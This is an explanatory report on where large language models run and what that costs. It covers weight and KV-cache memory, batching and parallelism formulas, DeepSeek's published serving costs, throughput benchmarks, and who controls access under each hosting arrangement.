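# Where AI models run: data-centre economics, chip ownership and control of access

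## What running a model requires, and the ways to get access to one

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece is. This lets it produce an answer, a summary or computer code. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train models, and training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up each model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model, a process called inference. For the largest models, inference happens mostly in data centres, on specialised chips owned by a small number of companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales and ownership, attributes most of the world's AI computing capacity to the hyperscalers, a term for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle.

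### From a typed question to a reply

When someone types a question into a chat app on a phone, the phone only sends the text and displays the reply. In the data centre, the host (the party that runs a model for others on machines it controls) checks the account and splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation marks. The tokens go to a server with several accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs). There the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. The host turns the tokens back into words and sends them to the phone, usually while the model is still generating the rest of the reply.

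For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to sit in the accelerators' own fast memory. At the common precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so the 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB. The larger Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone may download, needs 810 GB and at least eleven H100s at 16 bits, or 405 GB and at least eight H100s at 8 bits, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). At the paper's early-2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, eight H100s cost about $200,000, not including the server. Developers of closed models rarely disclose sizes, but Patel and Singh cite reports of a trillion weights or more for the largest models, which would take up at least two terabytes at 16 bits.

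A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic by using only some of its weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion. This doesn't save memory, because the choice of experts changes from token to token and all 93.4 GB must stay loaded. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), a paper from Google, reports that the design adds little to the cost of training but considerably increases the memory and communication that inference needs. The paper also notes that data-centre inference usually ran on one chip before language models arrived. The weights are now too big for one chip, so the chips that share a model must constantly exchange small messages while the user waits.

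The other large occupant of memory is the KV cache. Without it, the machine would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Instead it stores two sets of intermediate results, "keys" and "values", for each token already processed, and looks them up. The size in bytes at 16-bit precision is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2,

where the first 2 stands for keys and values and the last for two bytes per number. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, which gives 131,072 bytes for each token of conversation. At 4,096 tokens the cache is 537 MB. At 128K tokens, a length that Patel and Singh use to illustrate the scaling, it reaches 17.2 GB and outgrows the 16 GB of weights. Every conversation needs its own.

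Published figures differ on how much memory the larger Llama model, 405B, needs for a long conversation. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives about 500 KB per token, or roughly 65 GB at 128K tokens, while Solaiman and colleagues use 123 GB. A machine serving one such conversation would need eleven H100s in total by the lower figure and twelve by the higher.

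### Reading the prompt and producing tokens

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the machine processes the whole prompt at once, builds the KV cache and produces the first token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Prefill speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic, while decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

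*What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, puts Nvidia's B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and its memory bandwidth at about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. The chip therefore has to perform about 280 FLOP for every byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy.

To produce one token for one user with Llama 3 8B, the chip reads all 16 GB of weights and performs one multiplication and one addition with each weight, or one FLOP per byte. The reading takes 2 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 7 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. When the chip processes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. The chip still reads the weights once, in 2 milliseconds, but does a thousand times as much arithmetic, which takes about 7 milliseconds. These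 figures assume peak speeds that no real system reaches, and they leave out the cache and much else, but the difference between generating a token and processing a prompt is too large for these omissions to eliminate.

A host with many customers can narrow the gap in decode by batching their requests, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Someone running a model alone has no other users' requests to batch. Batching only partly closes the gap, because each user's KV cache must still be read separately at every step, and in long conversations those reads become the bottleneck.

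The rule for prefill also has an exception. Hosts may keep the cache for recurring text, such as a long document, in cheaper memory outside the accelerator and load it back when a new request uses the same text. Prefill then becomes limited by memory transfers, like decode, according to that work on offloading.

The two phases strain different parts of the hardware, so large hosts often run them on different servers, as Ma and Patterson report. According to *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal computer that could run a trillion-parameter model, owners of small machines often have to run both phases on the same hardware. Large hosts can therefore choose hardware to suit each phase, which individuals often cannot do.

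### Five forms of access

A user can reach a model in five ways, and they differ in who could take it away.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who controls the machine | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product, such as a chat app | The developer | The developer, often on rented hardware | The developer, and sometimes an employer or school that administers the account |
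| Developer's API | The developer | The developer, often on rented hardware | The developer; for an app's users, also the app's maker |
| Model on a cloud platform | The cloud company or the developer, depending on the service | Whichever of the two operates the service | The operator of the service |
| Rented accelerators with downloaded weights | The customer | The customer runs the software; the compute provider has the physical machine | The compute provider can end the rental, but cannot recall the weights |
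| Owned hardware with downloaded weights | The owner | The owner | The owner, unless someone seizes or disables the machine |

A user of a finished product has little more than an account. Under OpenAI's *Education Terms*, for example, OpenAI may suspend or revoke a teacher's access if it detects use that violates its policies, and the school can take control of the account.

An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to the model. OpenAI grants business customers a non-exclusive right to use its API, build it into their own applications and offer those applications to the public. Under its *Service Credit Terms*, OpenAI may suspend or terminate a customer's use. If it does, people who use that customer's application lose access to the model through it, even if they have never dealt with OpenAI.

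Cloud platforms are harder to classify, because different companies run the models in similar-looking services. On Amazon Bedrock, the model is run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that after the developer delivers a model, AWS copies it into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot access. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS may check whether customers break its own terms or the developer's. Some developers require that inputs and outputs be available for human review, though AWS states that it does not currently share this content with them. Customers can also buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through an AWS account and have Anthropic run it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* guide, Anthropic sets the usage limits and processes the prompts, while AWS handles identity and billing. The two services use separate pools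 of capacity, so a customer who signs up for both can switch if one fails.

When customers use Claude through Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic operates the service whether the model runs on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure or on Anthropic's own, according to Anthropic's guide *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Azure infrastructure. Customers therefore can't reliably tell from the company name on the bill who can stop the service.

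Renting accelerators gives the customer much more control. The customer picks the model, loads the weights and runs the software, and the compute provider supplies a machine. AWS, for example, offers DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, through its managed services and also lets customers run smaller versions on rented machines. An organisation that wants to stop its staff from using DeepSeek can block the managed versions with AWS's access controls, but AWS warns that these controls do not apply to copies on rented machines. AWS could still close the customer's account, in which case the customer would need another provider but would still have the weights.

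Ownership removes that dependence. According to Solaiman and colleagues, its benefits include stable access, privacy and freedom to modify the model, while its drawbacks include high initial cost and the need for technical skill. They also point out that outsiders can monitor a locally hosted model poorly or not at all, which helps protect hospital records but also helps criminals hide their plans. Small models need much less hardware. For example, a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model with 8 billion parameters (also called weights) can run on a personal computer.

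### Models and computing capacity

Many parties have access to a model or to computing capacity, but not both. A researcher may download Llama 3.1 405B but have no hardware that can run it. A company may rent a thousand accelerators and still be unable to run Claude on them, because Anthropic does not publish the weights. Model developers often rent their computing capacity too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the chips they use, and that OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google.

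The supply chain from chip to user therefore has many steps. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design accelerators, specialised factories make them, and assemblers build them into servers. Hyperscalers buy most of the servers. Others go to neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that concentrate on AI. CoreWeave is the largest of these. Developers rent capacity to run their models, other businesses build applications on those models, and the public uses the applications. One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs TPUs, owns data centres, develops its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. The supplier in each contract could refuse service, although suppliers differ greatly in what they can observe about how their machines are used.

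OpenAI has both published model weights and withheld them. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, starting in February with a version of 124 million parameters, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Nine months later it published the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, which takes about 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter and fits on an ordinary computer, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took 350 GB, and OpenAI offered it only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help fund its research; the models were so expensive to run that, without an API, few but larger companies could have benefited from them; and an API let it respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to a published model. OpenAI (2024) repeated the reasons about funding and misuse to the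 NTIA, a US government agency, but left out the one about running costs. It added that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers using its later models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers could have run those models on their own hardware.

The cost of hardware and the wish for control both favoured the data centre, and it is hard to tell from OpenAI's statements how much each counted. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to govern AI through its hardware. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that computing power suits this purpose because large installations are detectable, suppliers can withhold chips, regulators can count them, and very few companies make or house them. Their case for detectability rests on training, which takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, while running one copy of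 Llama 3.1 405B takes only eight to twelve. They also expect detection and exclusion to become harder as better algorithms and hardware reduce the computing power needed for a given capability.

The reasons for running models in data centres, and how much control this gives developers, cloud companies and governments, may depend on what the user wants. A company with millions of customers has to keep the cost of each token low, and shared machines help it do so. A group that wants a few copies of an open-weight model, and does not care what each token costs, needs a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips at 2025 prices, or a provider willing to rent them. Economies of scale alone would not stop such a group, but a developer keeping its model's weights secret might, for as long as they stay secret.

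## The theory of serving costs: memory, batches and shared machines

Batching saves money by serving many users with each read of a model's weights. Erdil (2025) calculates the savings in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. His full cost model covers memory, arithmetic and communication between chips, but the simplest version needs only five quantities and explains most of the difference in cost between a private machine and a shared one.

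### The cost of one token

Take a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and assume that conversations are short enough to ignore the KV cache. To produce one token for every user in a batch, the chip reads the weights once and does a separate round of arithmetic for each user. It can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower task sets the pace:

time per token = max( pN / B, 2Nb / C ).

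Here N is the number of weights and p is the number of bytes per weight, so the model takes up pN bytes of memory. B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C is the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP per second. The batch size, b, is the number of users who each get a token in the same step. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight.

Only the arithmetic grows with b. While the batch is small, reading takes longer than arithmetic, and the host can add users without slowing anyone down. Each step yields b tokens, so the chip time that the host pays for is

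chip time per token = max( pN / (bB), 2N / C ).

As the batch grows, the cost of reading falls and the cost of arithmetic stays the same. The two are equal when pN/B = 2Nb/C, which gives the efficient batch size:

b* = pC / (2B).

At b*, the host pays the lowest possible cost per token, and every user still gets tokens as fast as a lone user would. A larger batch makes users wait longer and saves the host nothing, so the host does better to start a second copy of the model. The formula no longer contains N, so b* is the same for large and small dense models.

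For example, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it needs two H100s. Erdil puts each chip at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second and $2 an hour. Each chip reads half the weights in 21.2 milliseconds per token, which adds up to 42.4 milliseconds of chip time. A lone user would therefore get 47 tokens a second and need almost six hours to generate a million, at a cost to the host of about $23.60.

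These figures give a b* of 303. (Slightly more exact chip specifications, 989 × 10¹² FLOP and 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, give 295.) If 303 people share the two chips, each still gets 47 tokens a second, and the cost falls to about $0.08 per million tokens.

No host gets that close to the limit. Chips do not sustain their peak speeds, so Erdil assumes 70% of the peak for arithmetic and 75% for memory, which raises the minimum to $0.11 and the lone user's cost to about $31. The simple formula also leaves out the KV cache, prompt processing, communication between chips and the hours when too few people are online. Erdil's fuller model includes the cache and communication. In it, Llama 3 70B runs on eight H100s with a batch of 127, at 69 tokens a second for each user and $0.52 per million tokens. That figure covers only chip rental, not staff or profit.

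### Larger batches for mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model does arithmetic with only its active weights, but a large batch makes the machine read nearly all of them, because different tokens need different experts. The efficient batch size therefore rises:

b* = pC / (2B) × (total weights / active weights).

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, a ratio of 18. At 8 bits, each weight takes half the space, but the H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so pC/(2B) is still 303. The efficient batch is therefore about 5,500 simultaneous requests, and the minimum cost is about $0.02 per million tokens.

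Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on TPUs at Google, derived the same rule in a 2026 blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, but got a batch size of about 2,400 for DeepSeek. He assumed that each token uses 32 of the model's 256 experts. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as 8. Pope's weight counts, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, would have given 5,700. He added that hosts usually run batches two or three times larger than the formula suggests, because real machines fall short of their peak efficiency. By either count, cheap service requires thousands of simultaneous requests.

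Small groups gain much less from sharing such a model. If tokens pick their experts at random, the share of experts that a batch needs is, in Erdil's formula,

1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ,

where s is the number of experts divided by the number that each token uses, or 32 for DeepSeek-V3. One user needs 3% of the experts, 32 users need 64% and 100 users need 96%. With 32 users, the machine reads about 20 times as much expert weight as it does for one, so sharing cuts the cost of that reading by only about a third for each of them. With a dense model, 32 users would cut it by 97%. An office that shares a private copy of DeepSeek-V3 therefore saves little by doing so, and batching pays off only once hundreds of people use the model at the same time.

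These percentages are approximate, because experts are not chosen at random and DeepSeek-V3 has some that every token uses. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) supports the basic idea with a test on a machine that kept Qwen3-235B, another Chinese mixture-of-experts model, on a solid-state drive and read about 12 GB of its 134 GB for each token. A similar formula predicted the machine's total speed to within 6% for one request and for eight simultaneous requests. At 32 requests, memory management broke down and the speed collapsed.

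### Testing the thousandfold claim

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope said the economics of serving users without batching "can be a thousand times worse". For a dense model on an H100, the formula gives a ratio of at most 303. For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio depends on how many weights the machine reads for a lone user. Pope assumes it reads all of them, which makes the ratio for DeepSeek-V3 about 5,500. Erdil assumes it reads only the 37 billion active weights, in which case the ratio is again 303 and the lone user pays about $6 per million tokens.

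That lower figure is too favourable to the lone user because it assumes that all the chips holding the model share the reading equally. The weights fill at least nine H100s, and if each chip holds different experts, a single token leaves many chips idle while the user pays for all of them. Communication between the chips also adds delay.

Erdil's full model includes the communication but not the uneven reading. It estimates that the fastest possible service for one DeepSeek-V3 user runs on 14 H100s and produces 215 tokens a second. At $2 an hour for each chip, that costs about $36 per million tokens, roughly 1,800 times the two-cent minimum. That minimum is a theoretical limit, however, and customers want quick answers. The setup that Erdil considers efficient for this model serves 247 users on 54 chips, at 116 tokens a second each, and costs $1.10 per million tokens. Serving one user at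 the fastest speed therefore costs about 33 times as much per token and is not quite twice as fast. For Llama 3 70B, it costs $31 per million tokens, about 60 times the $0.52 for shared service.

Pope's claim therefore holds relative to the theoretical minimum cost, but serving without batching costs tens of times as much as a service people would actually use. How much this matters depends on the number of tokens. A research group that needs ten million tokens from DeepSeek-V3 would pay about $360 without batching instead of $11. According to Choi and colleagues, OpenAI serves more than 250 million tokens per second. If its models cost the same to run as DeepSeek-V3, that traffic would cost about $275 a second with batching and $9,000 without.

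### Splitting a model across chips

Large batches require enough memory as well as enough users. Each token of a DeepSeek-V3 conversation adds about 60 KB to the KV cache, so 5,500 conversations of 4,096 tokens take up 1.35 terabytes, twice as much as the weights. The weights and caches together would fill at least 26 H100s, which have to work as one machine.

One way to divide the work is tensor parallelism, which cuts every weight matrix into pieces and gives each chip one piece. All the chips read at the same time, so tokens come faster. But after each multiplication the chips have to combine their results before any of them can go on. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, which makes 320 for every token of an 80-layer model like Llama 3 70B. The exchanges happen one after another, and each takes some time however little data it carries. With n chips and a delay of t for one hop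 between two of them, the total is roughly

network delay per token = 4 × layers × 2t × (√n − 1).

Adding chips shortens the reading time in proportion to n but lengthens this delay. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, with Erdil's value of one microsecond for t and a batch of 303. The calculation leaves out the caches and any limit on how much data the links can carry.

| H100s | Time to read weights | Network delay | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
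|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 | $0.08 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 | $0.09 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | $0.20 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | $1.13 |

Going from two chips to eight triples the speed at almost no extra cost per token. Beyond 26 chips, the host pays more for slower replies. One microsecond per exchange is also optimistic. The short online summary of the work, Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds per exchange, even for a single byte, on a standard eight-H100 server with a common communication protocol. At that rate, 320 exchanges take almost 10 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 100 tokens a second however fast the memory is.

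Expert parallelism divides a mixture-of-experts model by placing a few whole experts on each chip. The chips send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts, then collect the results. The amount of data sent depends on how many experts each token uses, and once there are more chips than experts per token, adding chips barely increases it. Erdil therefore considers expert parallelism to need far less communication between chips than tensor parallelism in large clusters.

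Spreading experts across chips does require good connections, since any chip may need to send data to any other. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope said DeepSeek's 256 experts would fit on one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which connects 72 GPUs directly, with four experts on each of 64 GPUs and eight GPUs left over. If the same layer of experts were split across two racks, about half the data would have to travel between them over links that are typically eight times slower. Pope therefore thinks the size of a rack limits the size of an expert layer. Choi and colleagues cite a 96-GPU system in which communication took up to 59% of the running time.

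A host can also use pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different chips or racks. The data then crosses between them only once per group of layers, so slow links do less harm. But each token still has to pass through all the layers in turn, so it arrives no sooner. The host also needs several batches in progress at once to keep all the chips busy. Erdil sees little use for this method in inference unless the model would not otherwise fit in memory.

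Fast links between chips matter, but hosts may be paying too much for them. Choi and colleagues measured communication on up to 32 H100s and used the results to model larger clusters running DeepSeek-V3. Layouts that connect chips directly to one another, as Google does with its TPUs, were 20.6 to 56.2% more cost-effective than clusters built around expensive switches. In the switched clusters, slower links raised throughput per dollar by up to 27%, partly because a host can split a large batch in two and process one half while the other half's data is in transit. Splitting a small batch can slow serving down, because the machine reads the weights twice, but small batches also produce short messages, which benefit less from fast links. If these results hold on real clusters of the modelled size, a newcomer would not need the most expensive network to compete, though it would still need dozens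 of chips in one place.

### Keeping shared machines busy

A host can start batches on a fixed schedule, whether or not they are full. Pope compares this to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds with whoever is on the platform. A request that just misses one batch waits at most 20 milliseconds for the next, and its first token arrives another 20 milliseconds later. But a nearly empty batch costs as much to run as a full one, so the host needs a steady stream of requests.

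Pooling many users makes demand steadier. Suppose each user is receiving tokens 1% of the time, independently of the others. Among 100 users, one is active on average, but a host that wants enough room for nearly every moment (three standard deviations above the average) needs about four places and fills a quarter of them on average. With 10,000 users, it needs 130 places for an average of 100 active users and fills 77%. With a million users, it needs 10,300 for an average of 10,000 and fills 97%. Random fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of users, so a large host needs proportionally less spare capacity.

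Real users do not act independently, since most work during the day and sleep at night. Choi and colleagues note that builders usually size their clusters for the expected peak, often with a little to spare. Adding more customers in the same time zone would not fill those machines at night. A host can use its machines more evenly if it has customers on several continents or work that can wait until the evening.

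Idle time raises the cost per token of a private machine even more than the lack of a batch does. A lone user of Llama 3 70B pays $23.60 per million tokens only if the two chips generate text without a break. If the user rents them around the clock and generates text 1% of the time, the cost is $2,360 per million tokens. Renting by the hour avoids most of the extra cost, if a provider has chips free when the user wants them.

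A host needs heavy traffic to fill a batch, but far less than Google or OpenAI handles. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope multiplied a batch of 2,000 by about 64 steps per second to get 128,000 tokens per second. He recalled that Google had announced traffic of hundreds of millions of tokens per second for its Gemini models, about a thousand times more. The corrected batch of 5,500 at 50 steps per second gives 275,000 tokens per second, about a nine-hundredth of OpenAI's traffic. If the average customer receives text for 100 seconds a day and use is spread evenly, a host would need almost five million customers to fill that batch, or 5,500 software agents working continuously.

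Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, thought a thousandth of Gemini's traffic was still a lot, but Solmaz (2026), in *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*, an AI-assisted summary, considers it within reach of any serious provider. A host needs a separate batch for every model it offers, so one with twenty models needs much more traffic than one with a single popular model. Even so, the savings from batching stop growing at a size far below that of the largest companies. These savings can explain why few people run a model like DeepSeek-V3 alone, but hundreds of hosts could be large enough to get them in full, so the dominance of a handful of companies must have other causes.

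### Distance from the user

An ordinary chat can run on a machine on another continent. A signal to a distant server and back can take around 100 milliseconds, according to Erdil, while a reply of 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second takes 10 seconds to generate. The host sends the tokens as the model produces them, so the user waits for the round trip only once, which adds about 1% to the total time.

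Chips that share a model must be close together. If tensor parallelism linked chips in two cities, with a delay of 10 milliseconds for each of the 320 exchanges per token, one token would take more than three seconds. So while a country's users can depend entirely on data centres abroad, the operator of a fast service cannot easily spread one copy of a large model over many small sites. Pipeline parallelism tolerates distance better because data crosses between sites only a few times per token.

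Distance matters more when a program calls the model many times and has to wait for each answer. If the network adds a tenth of a second to each call, a hundred calls take 10 seconds longer. Distance also matters for live speech and for controlling machinery, where even a tenth of a second is noticeable.

### Long conversations

In long conversations, the formula has to include the KV cache. If each token of context takes up k bytes of cache and a conversation has L tokens, the machine has to read

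pN / b + kL

bytes for every token it generates. A larger batch reduces the first term but not the second, since each user has a separate cache.

Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights that take up 244 GB. Its cache grows by about 360 KB per token, so at 100,000 tokens the machine reads 36 GB of cache for each new token. On H100s at $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million tokens, whatever the batch size. A lone user also pays the full cost of reading the weights, which brings the total to about $47. Batching can therefore cut the cost by at most a factor of eight, compared with about 300 in short conversations.

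Memory capacity reduces the saving further. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, enough for the weights and eleven of these conversations. With eleven users, each would pay just under $10 per million tokens, about a fifth of what one user would pay alone. The arithmetic units start to fall idle at much shorter context lengths. Beyond about 2,300 tokens, reading a user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic, whatever the batch size.

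Developers can design models with smaller caches. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the keys and values, at about 60 KB per token. According to Erdil, this should make long conversations about six times cheaper than with Mistral Large 2 if speed does not matter. The compression requires more arithmetic, which can become the bottleneck at around 10,000 tokens. Other designs read only part of the cache for each token, but Solmaz notes that output quality suffers if they skip too much. Solmaz also reports that Google charges 50% more per token for Gemini 3.1 when the context exceeds 200,000 tokens. This fits the theory, although companies also set prices for other reasons.

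Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), two researchers at the chip company AMD, argue in *The qs Inequality* that long contexts are a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models. The many experts take up memory that could hold KV caches, so fewer users fit in a batch. Each expert then processes only a fraction of that smaller batch, one thirty-second on average in DeepSeek-V3. The researchers calculate that with 128K tokens of context, a dense model of the same quality would produce 4.5 times as many tokens on the same hardware.

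That dense model is hypothetical. Its size is an estimate based on the training results of older models, and it would also cost more to train. The rule for comparing how many weights the two kinds of model read assumes that a batch uses nearly all the experts. With a single user, the mixture-of-experts model reads less, because it reads only its active weights while the dense model reads all of its weights. The argument therefore applies mainly to hosts with medium-sized batches.

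### Users who pay for speed, and models that need little memory

By the simplest formula, a batch smaller than b* costs more per token and is no faster, because reading the weights takes just as long. On real clusters a smaller batch is faster, because with fewer users the caches are smaller and the chips exchange less data. According to imec, as a host adds users, total output at first rises quickly and each user notices little. Later, the caches take up most of the reading time, so replies slow down sharply and total output barely grows.

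Fast services therefore run smaller batches than the cheapest possible service would. Erdil's efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 serves 247 users at a time, far fewer than 5,500. That number assumes that the value of a token rises with the fourth power of its speed, although he found that about the third power fit the prices and speeds on offer in 2024. If customers cared less about speed, the best batch would be larger and the price lower. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), services that need quick responses typically use small batches, and memory bandwidth is then the main limit on mixture-of-experts models.

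Some companies sell faster output at a higher price. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel mentioned "fast modes" for coding assistants that deliver tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Pope attributed the difference mainly to batch size. A "slow mode" would save much less, because once the batch is large, the remaining cost comes from each user's own arithmetic and cache reading, which waiting longer does not reduce.

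A lone user can recover some of the efficiency lost by not batching through speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. If the small model predicts four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, Erdil's formula gives about three tokens per reading. In his model, the technique raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost by only 12%. Large hosts use it too, but it helps least when the batch is already full, because it reduces reading and not arithmetic.

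For small models, the lone user's penalty is just as large in relative terms but small in dollars. Llama 3 8B fits on a single chip and needs no links to others. By the simple formula, a lone user pays about $2.70 per million tokens on a rented H100, while 303 users sharing the chip pay less than one cent each. A user generating 10,000 tokens a day would therefore save less than three cents a day by sharing, provided that the rental covers only the seconds in use. On a computer the user already owns, the only added cost is electricity, if the memory is fast enough to produce text at a useful speed.

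## Measured throughput and prices of hosted models

In March 2025 DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its serving costs. It covers two models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, which is the same size, over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. The service ran on an average of 226.75 servers, with a peak of 278. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. According to The Decoder, the models took in 608 billion tokens that day and produced 168 billion. DeepSeek read 56.3% of the input from a cache instead of processing it again.

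DeepSeek assumed that each chip rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil does. The day therefore cost

226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072,

which matches the company's own total. DeepSeek also reported average speeds per server of about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill and 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. At $16 an hour for a server, that works out at $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Multiplied by the day's traffic, these rates come to about $87,100, so the figures are at least consistent with one another.

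Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, which implies that about 90,000 replies were in progress at any moment. Erdil's efficient setup for the same model is more than five times as fast for each user and costs $1.10 per million tokens.

DeepSeek also calculated that the day's revenue would have been $562,027 if every user had paid R1's prices at the time, with about two-thirds of it coming from output. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists those prices as $0.14 per million input tokens found in the cache, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. DeepSeek put its theoretical profit at 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue.

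DeepSeek warned that its actual revenue was "substantially lower", according to ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*. V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The cost figure is also incomplete because it covers only chip rental. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used its models, and did not include those hours in the cost. Using all 278 servers for inference all day would have cost $106,752, or 23% more.

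DeepSeek's service used only 2,224 chips at its peak. The traffic that Choi and colleagues attribute to OpenAI is about 28 times DeepSeek's, even when DeepSeek's input tokens are included.

### How software fills the batch

Early serving software fell far short of the theoretical batch size. It started a group of requests together and admitted new ones only after the longest reply had finished. If one reply ran to 2,000 tokens and the others to 100, most places in the batch were empty most of the time. Continuous batching fixes this by letting finished requests leave and new ones join after every token.

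Memory also limited the batch size, because software typically reserved enough for the longest conversation a user might have. An H100 running Llama 3 8B has 64 GB left after the weights. If the host reserves space for 4,096 tokens per user, 119 users fit, well below the efficient batch of about 300. If conversations average 500 tokens and take up only the space they need, more than 900 fit. vLLM, an open-source program from 2023, made this possible by dividing the cache into small blocks, or pages, and assigning them as a conversation grows, similar to how operating systems manage a computer's memory.

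Such software is free, so small hosts can use it too. Two months after DeepSeek's disclosure, the team behind SGLang, another open-source serving program, tried to match DeepSeek's performance on 12 rented servers with eight H100s each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that, with 2,000-token prompts, each server processed 52,300 input tokens or produced 22,300 output tokens a second. The developers of vLLM later reported 2,200 tokens a second per chip on H200s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but more and faster memory.

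| Result for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | Output tokens per second per chip | Cost per million output tokens at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit, H100 | 27,000 | $0.02 |
| SGLang team, H100 | 2,790 | $0.20 |
| vLLM team, H200 | 2,200 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek's live service, H800 | 1,850 | $0.30 |

The costs in the table cover only the chips that generate replies. DeepSeek's own result is the lowest, as expected for live traffic, which is harder to serve than a test because prompts vary in length and users come and go. DeepSeek's input figure of 73,700 tokens per second includes text from the cache. Without that text, each of its servers processed about 32,000 tokens per second, compared with the SGLang team's 52,300.

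All three results are at or below about a tenth of the theoretical limit. But 96 rented chips produced at least as much output per chip as a service with more than 2,000. A host with enough customers to keep a dozen servers busy could therefore get most of the savings from batching, at least on this model. That fits the calculation that hundreds of hosts could be large enough.

### The price of speed

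SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that measures how the cost of a token changes with the speed each user gets. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) introduced the current version and the new name, which replaced InferenceMAX. Each cost comparison fixes the model, the type of task and the number of tokens per second for each user, but the serving software and numerical precision can differ from chip to chip. SemiAnalysis converts the output into dollars using its own estimates of hardware costs.

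In one configuration, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The chips cost the same either way, so users paid about 30 times as much per token for ten times the speed. Erdil's calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gave a similar factor of 33, though at different speeds.

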